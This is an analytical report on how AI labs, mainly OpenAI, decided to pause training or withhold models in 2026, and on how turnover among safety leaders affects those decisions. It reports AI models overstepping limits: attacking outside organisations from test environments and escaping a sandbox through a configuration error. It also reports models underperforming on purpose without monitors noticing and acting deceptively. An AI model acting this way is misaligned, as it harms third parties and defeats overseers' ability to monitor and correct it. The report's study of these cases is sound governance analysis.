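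OpenAI has since changed its rule for alarms so that the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is close to the reactor operator's rule, because staff are now expected to stop when in doubt. However, with three teams alerted, each has a reason to assume that another will act. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but has not said publicly which posts will have these powers.

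### The August restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a written threshold leading to a stop. OpenAI had tested Astra over the previous few days, and on the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next day it announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company interpreted the evaluators' result using a framework written well before the model existed. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)), but as far as anyone has said, the government had no part in the decision.

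OpenAI may not strictly have had to stop anything. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt only once a model has reached "Critical", and OpenAI did not give Astra that rating until 1 September, in the same post in which it judged the safeguards good enough for release. For the 25 days before that, Astra was only possibly "Critical", and OpenAI rightly used the time to strengthen its controls. A less careful company could leave a model in this uncertain category until it was ready to launch, and so never have to halt.

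The training pause went beyond what the framework required. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the delay to its research must have cost far more, but the company has not given a figure.

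Altman defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Under the company's rules, the chief executive or his designee makes such decisions, so Altman is the most likely person to have made this one. But he wrote "we", and outsiders cannot tell whether he ordered the pause, approved a proposal from the safety staff, or gave way to a board that insisted on it.

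OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place. The company described the requirements in some detail but did not say who had checked that the run met them.

### Who cleared Astra for release

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first "Critical" model and would be released soon. Most paying customers would get the model, but only a limited group of testers would get its full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The rollout began two days later. Discussing the launch with reporters, Greg Brockman said that "safety has to become our top priority" (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

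Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, wrote that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. This gives the impression that the committee cleared the release, but he did not report that it had met about Astra or voted on it. He added that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's views.

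OpenAI (2025) described a narrower power, which is only to delay a release. A body with this power can let a model through by doing nothing, but a Qualified Person cannot release a batch of medicine that way. OpenAI's two posts about the Astra release, on 1 and 3 September, mention neither the SSC nor the SAG, so the public cannot tell whether the SSC studied the evidence for days and decided not to delay the model or only received a short briefing.

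Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the committee, so he could not have voted on the release as a member. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By that standard, nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge the committee's work on Astra.

OpenAI published much of the evidence behind the release. In a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling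 what it wrote in its reasoning, and that when evaluators told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This weakens the good results a little, because a model that can hide poor behaviour may look better in tests than it is.

On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a different finding, that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The Next Web reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The finding does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to release a model with its filters on. But the company and an independent tester reached opposite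 conclusions about whether Astra was better behaved than earlier models, and the public learned of the disagreement 25 days after the launch. An outside body with the power to delay a release could have required the two sets of evaluators to find out why their results differed before the launch.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again less than a month after restarting the large run. A research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, had used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September. The later date is more likely, because OpenAI restarted training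 on 1 October and said the pause lasted 11 days.

This seems to be the incident in which, as David Robinson complained, somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If the alarm was serious enough for the rule to apply, the staff on duty took five times as long as it allowed. They may have been checking whether the alarm was false, but the rule is meant to limit the time spent on such checks.

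OpenAI set a harder test for this restart than it is known to have set in August. It had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems to find ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. Engineers fixed the weaknesses, and training resumed with no internet access. The company said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). This is useful evidence, although OpenAI itself designed the test and decided that the result was good enough.

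Earlier in the year, OpenAI had taken a model out of internal use and then given some employees access again under strict controls, which it later relaxed to reduce interruptions. It argued that this gradual return let it find and fix gaps before more people used the model, since deployment reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss (IT Brief UK). Robinson criticises the practice of learning from deployment, but it is easier to defend when the company starts with a few closely watched users and can still withdraw the model.

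OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained the restart in a blog post on 23 October, too late for anyone outside the company to influence the decision by objecting. The September pause meets the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues except that it lacks a named person. It has a date, a length that others can measure, and a stop that somebody used.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra never came out

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier versions and more inclined to go beyond its instructions to finish a task, according to Jackson. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version was less lazy than the old one but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next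 Astra model over safety worries*).

This is the strongest evidence so far for placing safety staff under research managers. The head of safety explained in public why the company had given up a major product, the day before its annual developer conference, when some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Critics of the arrangement had feared that safety objections would never reach the company's leaders.

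But she did not say that the decision was hers. She also described a trade-off between a model that goes too far and one that gives up too easily, which matters to customers as well as to safety staff. A product manager might have opposed the launch for much the same reasons, since businesses don't want a model that misreports what it has done. The decision may therefore show less about the power of safety staff than it first appears to. A model that customers loved and safety staff distrusted would be a harder test of that power.

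Jackson doubts cynics' suggestion that OpenAI cancelled the model to attract attention, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. He thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the release, but that no private company should make that choice, because competitors may choose differently, and so may OpenAI next time. His argument applies whoever inside OpenAI made the decision. If OpenAI had released the model, nobody outside the company would have had the test results in time to object.

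OpenAI did not tell ITPro whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Most of the year's serious incidents happened during internal tests and training, so a model too unreliable for customers may still be dangerous in the laboratory. Cancelling the release protected OpenAI's customers, but it did not by itself protect other organisations from an incident like the one that affected Hugging Face.

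### What happened before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the news about its cancelled predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model, so the new release may be a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra, though the company has not confirmed this. Reinforcement learning had resumed on 1 October, which left at most 47 days for repairs, testing and the decision to release.

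The new model also carries more recognised risks than the first Astra. OpenAI rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry, and it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for speeding up AI research (InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)). In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with performance and price.

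Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but does not report how the new model did on the same tests. Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity names anyone who approved the new model's release. Bloomberg reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both are ordinary reasons for a company to want a November launch, and they are also why it would help to know who could have postponed it.

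The four groups of embedded evaluators could hardly have stopped or delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, because they signed their agreements with OpenAI only the day before its launch. OpenAI must have made the release decision largely without them, though they may influence later models.

### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three incidents it found, and a fourth it found later, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems from a test environment run by another company. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

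According to Axios, Anthropic had argued on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest 186-page report. That argument is compatible with the halt, which covered particular tests and training environments, not the models themselves. Anthropic's rules are unclear on whether halting an outside test requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to sign.

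Anthropic looked for these incidents because a competitor had admitted to one, and it might otherwise have found them much later or not at all. A laboratory that publishes an embarrassing report can make both itself and its rivals safer. This is a good argument for requiring such reports by law, since the company bears the embarrassment alone while others get much of the benefit.

Meta has the thinnest record. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it served as an example of a company managing by itself. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so neither the board nor the other shareholders could easily force him to delay a model, though a safety team may well be able to persuade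 him to.

### Who caused the stops

OpenAI's own tests or alarms were the immediate reason for the stop in all six of its cases, although Hugging Face had discovered the July attack first. Anthropic's staff found their incidents in the company's own records. Meta's case is the only one in which it is unclear who found the problem. People inside a laboratory are therefore usually the first to learn that something is wrong with a model, which supports having safety staff close to the work.

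The evidence on who stopped a model is much weaker than the evidence on who found the problem. The public record does not identify the person who made any of the eight decisions. The chief executive is a reasonable guess for OpenAI's August training pause and for Meta's delay, but the evidence on the other six is too weak to support a guess at any one person.

There is no known case of a separate safety function refusing and the company obeying. The August restrictions on Astra are the closest, because the SAG is supposed to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention the group. No board is known to have stopped anything either. The SSC could have delayed Astra but, as far as anyone knows, did not. It may have pressed privately for the August pause, in which case its members would deserve some credit.

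Outsiders did not order any of the stops, but they probably caused some indirectly. Before July, OpenAI's executives had answered warnings about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. In August they stopped training for two weeks. In between, OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams, but it had also attacked another company and had to explain this to the public, the press and the White House. The attack seems the better explanation for the change, since the new reporting lines were only a few weeks old. If that is right, the stops of 2026 are weak evidence that any particular internal structure works, because executives in almost any structure would probably have acted after such a public incident.

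All of this evidence is what the companies chose to disclose. A laboratory gains more credit by announcing that it held back a model than by announcing that it refused a safety team's request for a delay. Jackson notes that OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government medical data, and that the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. The eight known stops cannot show how often safety staff succeed, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times they asked.

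OpenAI could close much of this gap without revealing anything about its models. It would need to add two sentences to each announcement, one giving the SAG's recommendation and its date, and the other naming the person who accepted or rejected it.

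## What turnover does to safety decisions

If OpenAI named the person responsible for each release decision, the name would probably change often. Since late 2023 the company has had three Heads of Preparedness and three heads of safety systems, counting an interim one. Each newcomer inherited tests, safeguards and promises that somebody else had chosen, and one started two days before a major launch. Showing that any of these changes altered a decision is much harder than counting them.

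### Who held the jobs, and for how long

The table covers the two OpenAI posts and, for comparison, the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the most similar post at Google DeepMind. "Reassignment" means the person moved to another job in the same company.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 (disputed) | Mid-July 2024 | Reassignment |
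| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 | About 24 March 2025 | Reassignment, apparently by choice |
| | Vacant | About 24 March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | Between late July and 18 August 2026 (disputed) | Reassignment |
| | Nobody publicly named | August 2026 | | |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | 2023 | August or November 2024 (disputed) | Promotion or resignation, depending on the date |
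| | Johannes Heidecke | August or November 2024 (disputed) | July 2026 | Left the company |
| | Saachi Jain, interim | July 2026 | | |
| OpenAI, SAG chair | Sandhini Agarwal | About February 2025 | Not public | Planned one-year rotation; left the company in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 | October 2024 | Handover to another founder; stayed at the company |
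| | Jared Kaplan | October 2024 | None known | |
| Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment | Anca Dragan | 2024 | None known | |

OpenAI announced the preparedness team, with Madry as its leader, on 26 October 2023. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* dates the team from December, when OpenAI introduced its first framework. In July 2024, OpenAI removed Madry from the post and gave him a job working on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

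It was not very clear from public reports who took over. Reuters (2024) reported that Quiñonero Candela and Weng would run the team "in the meanwhile". But Altman wrote, in a post that Verdict quoted, that they were doing so "as part of unifying our safety work", which sounds more permanent. In another report, Reuters relayed that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work.

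Quiñonero Candela had already been working on healthcare for three weeks when he announced his move in April 2025, describing himself as an intern. The post then stayed vacant for more than ten months, longer than anyone has held it. OpenAI advertised it in about the ninth month. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, dates Scandinaro's appointment to 3 February 2026. Scandinaro had left the post by 18 August, or by the end of July if the Financial Times was right about his team. Constantin reports that he now works on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves.

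Preparedness therefore had a publicly named head for 23 of the 36 months from November 2023 to October 2026, or 64 per cent. The figure would be 67 per cent if Scandinaro stayed in the post until mid-August, and 42 per cent if Quiñonero Candela was only filling in. From April 2025, the post had a named head for only six of 19 months.

All three heads stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, so the job does not fit the popular picture of safety leaders resigning very well. OpenAI seems to have been unsure whether it wanted a single leader. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Eight months later the company advertised for one person to lead it, and by August 2026 it was again describing a group of specialists.

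The dates for safety systems are less certain. PYMNTS, citing Wired, reports that Heidecke, who joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over when Weng left to help found a start-up. However, TechCrunch reported in November 2024 that Weng had become vice-president of research and safety that August, so Heidecke may have succeeded her in August. Mia Glaese received the same title in 2026, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it a new role. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says Robinson led safety systems from 2024, but this is probably a mistake. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes him more narrowly as leading transparency work on the safety team.

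Jain became interim head in July while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. By August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). She may have been given the permanent job, or the spokesperson may simply have omitted "interim".

A departure is not always final. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on making AI useful to businesses, then announced his return on 19 October. He wrote in a post, reproduced in La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026), that AI progress had entered "a different regime". He will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had asked him to return. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) notes that neither man gave a formal title for Madry, so he may have a great deal of influence over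 the company's strategy without a defined part in release decisions.

### The departures of summer 2026

Heidecke's departure was the most directly relevant to releases, because his team's work included safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. After OpenAI decided to merge safety with research, he told staff he was leaving. The merger may therefore have prompted him to go, but he might already have been planning to leave, and OpenAI may have timed the merger around his departure.

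Joshua Achiam had resigned a few days earlier, Gizmodo reported. He had led the Mission Alignment team from September 2024 until OpenAI closed it, and then spent about five months as chief futurist. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, took her post in August 2025, according to CTech, and left after less than a year. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Neither is known to have had a formal part in approving models, so when they left, the company probably lost more general criticism than scrutiny of particular launches.

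Fidji Simo's case is different because her reason for stepping down is public and unrelated to safety. She went on medical leave in April after a relapse of a chronic illness (Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026)). In July she gave up her post and became a part-time adviser. She had been in charge of deploying OpenAI's most advanced systems, and Greg Brockman took over the product side of her work. Her exit could have affected release decisions as much as Heidecke's did, because a launch depends on both how hard the product side pushes for it and how firmly the safety side resists.

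Some of the other departures were probably the company's decision. Axios quotes a source who called the wider changes a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, and concludes that strategy explains them better than the industry's usual competition for staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports Brockman's view that OpenAI is so closely watched that "every departure gets scrutinized". He has a point; the same article counts 14 senior people who had left OpenAI in 2026 by late August, including the heads of revenue and data centres.

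Besides Robinson, Mint lists ten prominent people who left OpenAI, three of whom worked on safety, ethics or the long-term effects of AI. We would need to know how many safety leaders and other leaders OpenAI employed to tell whether safety leaders leave more often. Tom's Guide rightly warns against assuming that the departures all stemmed from a shared disagreement.

### Two "High" ratings without an established head

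OpenAI made a cautious safety decision while it had no Head of Preparedness. In July 2025, nearly four months into the vacancy, it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it chose the higher rating as a precaution.

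Other people were doing much of the job. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the SAG, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. In June Heidecke told Axios that he expected some of OpenAI's next models to reach "High" in biology. The people doing this work were also using a framework that Quiñonero Candela had helped write before he left.

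OpenAI first gave a "High" rating for cyber abilities to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on 5 February 2026, two days after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment. OpenAI again described the rating as a precaution. Scandinaro can have contributed very little to the rating. OpenAI had warned in December that its coming models might reach this level, and The Decoder's report on his appointment, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, already mentioned a "high" cyber rating.

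After he moved, OpenAI had still not publicly named a new Head of Preparedness when it rated Astra "Critical" in September or GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI research in November. As far as is known, OpenAI has never made a first "High" or "Critical" rating under a Head of Preparedness who had been in the job for more than two days.

The process may work without a Head of Preparedness, or the title may have carried little authority to begin with. OpenAI's rules support both conclusions, since they give the Head of Preparedness no individual say in a release. The title might still have mattered when the right person held it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his authority was largely personal, and OpenAI could not pass it on by giving somebody else the title.

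The ratings are also a selective sample, because they cover only cases in which OpenAI chose caution. In April 2025, three weeks into the vacancy, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. It is unclear whether a Head of Preparedness would have objected. Problems also occurred while the post was filled. Quiñonero Candela still held it when OpenAI released its deep research tool, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and Scandinaro held it when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

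The Head was supposed to build new tests and revise the framework as well as rate models, and a vacancy may do more harm to that work than to the ratings. If nobody commissions a test in May because the post is empty, the company may not notice until a model needs that test the following spring. On the public evidence, the Head had little formal authority over releases, but leaving the post empty could still have done harm.

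### How a change of person can change a decision

The simplest thing a laboratory loses when staff leave is knowledge of past exceptions. In the invented case of Heron, the company withheld the web browser from customers until its evaluators had tested a new filter. Suppose Tom Adeyemi, the reviewer, had accepted the filter only for the first 40 business customers and wanted another round of tests before any wider release. He mentioned this to Helen Marsh in a corridor, and neither wrote it down. By September, both have moved on. Adeyemi's successor sees that the filter passed its tests in May and approves the browser for everyone. She has followed the file correctly, but it omits the condition that made the exception reasonable.

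A good record prevents much of this, and the handover material that British banks must prepare for new senior managers serves the same purpose. OpenAI's records may have been inadequate. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". A head who is reassigned does less damage than one who leaves the company, because his successor can still ask him questions. Madry remained at OpenAI for almost two years after he left Preparedness. However, Scandinaro had no current head to learn from, and the last one had left the post ten months earlier.

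Interim leaders may have less freedom to make safety decisions. If evaluators bring an interim head of safety a strange result a week before a launch, she can ask for a delay, but she knows that the managers whose launch she would delay may soon decide whether to make her permanent. Her colleagues may also ignore a new rule if they expect the next head to drop it. She will probably put off long projects, such as designing a better test, because somebody else may cancel them. Some interim leaders have more freedom, especially those who do not want the permanent job. Jain was interim when she publicly explained why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, so she had at least some part in that decision.

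Turnover also gives executives more chances to choose someone who agrees with them. An executive who has lost three arguments with a safety leader will remember them when he interviews successors, and may find one candidate more "pragmatic" than another. If he does this at each vacancy, the company's standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Scandinaro's appointment is evidence against this at OpenAI. Altman hired him from a rival with a reputation for caution and promised to work with him on "the changes we will need across our entire company" (Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer*). But about six months later Scandinaro had a narrower job, and OpenAI has not said which changes he made.

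A resignation can be a warning. When Miles Brundage left in 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence, and Robinson publicly criticized OpenAI's culture when resigning in October 2026. Such warnings are more credible because the people who gave them also gave up well-paid jobs. But each person can resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees the evidence. The public learns little when somebody leaves without explaining why, as Heidecke did, as far as is known.

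In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave when an organisation declines. Those who remain are then less likely to complain. Daniel Kokotajlo's description of the exits from OpenAI in 2024 fits this pattern. He told Fortune that people were "individually giving up" and that nobody had organised the departures. Although a single resignation may alert the public, a dozen quiet ones leave the company with fewer people to raise the next problem.

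New people can also improve decisions, because they have no need to defend the old ones. After the shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where operators had slept on duty, the owner's chief executive and president both left, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers. Keeping the experienced team would probably not have made the plant safer. OpenAI gave a similar reason for rotating the SAG's chair each year, saying this would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". A planned rotation also gives the outgoing chair time to prepare her successor.

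### What research on other fields has found

Researchers have studied turnover among managers most closely in health care. Nicholas Castle surveyed 420 American nursing homes for *Administrator turnover and quality of care in nursing homes* (2001). On average, 43 per cent of administrators left each year, and homes with higher turnover tended to do worse on several measures of care, such as how many residents had pressure ulcers. In *Turnover begets turnover* (2005), a study of 419 homes, he found that a 10 per cent rise in turnover among top managers was associated with a 21 per cent rise in the odds that the home was losing many of its nurse aides. A laboratory could have the same problem if evaluators follow a leader they trust to another company.

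The ward is probably a closer comparison than the whole nursing home, because a ward manager supervises particular safety routines. *The effect of nurse manager turnover on patient fall and pressure ulcer rates* (Warshawsky, Rayens and colleagues, 2013) followed 23 nursing units in two American hospitals. The odds that patients would develop pressure ulcers were about three times as high in units whose manager had changed. With so few units, this estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from one and a half times to almost seven.

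These studies cannot easily tell whether turnover harmed care or whether managers were leaving badly run places. Antwi and Bowblis (2018) addressed this problem for ordinary nurses, rather than managers, in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality in Nursing Homes*. They used the fact that fewer nurses quit when local unemployment is high, whatever their nursing home is like. In their Californian sample, a rise of 10 percentage points in turnover led to 2.2 more faults at each inspection, an increase of 19 per cent. An ordinary comparison of the same homes showed an increase of only about 1 per cent, so it missed most of the harm, although one might have expected it to exaggerate the harm.

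However, *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, a working paper by Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), found little evidence that changing the chief executive affected an English public hospital's performance. The paper used about ten years of data to track chief executives who moved between hospitals, and found that their pay differed. Large hospitals keep many of the same routines and experienced doctors whoever is in charge. AI laboratories have far fewer settled routines, so an individual might make more difference there.

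The best evidence that it matters how somebody left comes from schools. *The Impacts of Principal Turnover* (Bartanen, Grissom and Rogers, 2019) compared schools in Missouri and Tennessee before and after their principal changed with similar schools that kept theirs. Pupils' test results fell slightly in the following year, by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The drop was larger when the principal moved to another school. When the authorities had demoted the principal, results did not fall, and later they sometimes improved. An experienced and effective replacement made up for most of the loss. Averaging all these cases together would hide the fact that some changes were harmful and others useful.

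There is little direct evidence on bank risk officers who leave. *Who Disciplines Bank Managers?* (Schaeck, Čihák and colleagues, 2012) examined executives of American banks too small to expect a government rescue. Banks that were already risky or losing money were more likely to dismiss an executive, and there was only limited evidence that performance improved afterwards. Because the risk often came before the dismissal, a simple comparison of banks with and without dismissals could make dismissals look like the cause of the risk.

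Research on nuclear plants has paid more attention to owners than to individual managers. Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent power companies, and some people feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that kept their owners and found that safety generally improved after the sale. The new owners had different financial incentives as well as new managers, so the study cannot show that the managers caused the improvement. But it shows that a dangerous industry can change many of its owners and managers without becoming less safe, at least when operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the commission's resident inspectors remain in place.

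*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) comes closest to a fair test of whether one executive matters. It used Danish hospital records to see what happened to companies when an executive fell ill. Profits and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but there was no similar effect for other senior executives. If laboratories resemble those companies, losing a Head of Preparedness would change less than losing a chief executive. But profit is a poor measure of a safety leader's work, because her most useful decisions may reduce it.

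Together, these studies suggest that turnover does some harm on average when the person who leaves was good at the job and nobody prepared the successor. They do not provide a figure applicable to OpenAI.

### Separating turnover from its causes

OpenAI has had three Heads of Preparedness and a handful of important ratings, which is far too few for statistical analysis. The vacancies also came after the first two heads' terms, when the models were more capable. A model from 2026 would probably have been rated more dangerous than one from 2024 under any head, so it would be misleading to use a simple count to link OpenAI's most serious ratings to the lack of a Head of Preparedness.

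Several things also changed at once. Within about two months in early 2025, Agarwal became chair of the SAG, Quiñonero Candela left his post and OpenAI rewrote the framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Glaese, lost Heidecke and Agarwal, reassigned Scandinaro, and discovered that its agents had attacked another company. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests", as Constantin reports. If OpenAI became more careful that August, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

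A safety leader's departure may also be a result of poor safety decisions rather than their cause. A leader who loses an important argument in March may resign in July. A poor decision in August would then look like a result of her departure, although both followed from the executives' decision in March. The public cannot check this, because the laboratories do not publish the objections or the replies. Even the people involved may disagree, since a manager can sincerely remember a discussion as friendly when the employee remembers it as the reason she left.

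Planned rotations would show the effect of turnover more clearly than resignations, because their dates are set a year ahead and so can't result from a dispute about a particular model. If OpenAI keeps to one-year terms for the SAG's chair, an independent researcher could compare decisions from the six months before and after each handover with decisions from the same months at laboratories that had no handover. Simo's illness offers a similar comparison because its timing had nothing to do with any model.

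The researcher would need to count small decisions, because there are too few releases to compare. She could count how many days of testing each model received, what share of reviewers' objections led to a change, and how often a new chair approved something that broke a condition her predecessor had set. Then she could do the same for unplanned departures. If standards dropped after resignations but not after rotations, the likely cause would be poor preparation or whatever had made people resign. If they dropped after both, even a well-planned handover would harm safety decisions, and laboratories would have a good reason to keep safety leaders in their jobs longer.

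A laboratory could run a simpler test of how much knowledge is lost. It could take 20 old release files, each with an exception whose condition no longer holds, and ask qualified staff from another team to decide whether to approve the next release. Half the staff, picked at random, would also get handover notes from the previous decision-maker. If both groups missed equally many of the lapsed conditions, better notes would not help much, and the laboratory would need to have the old and new leaders work side by side for a while.
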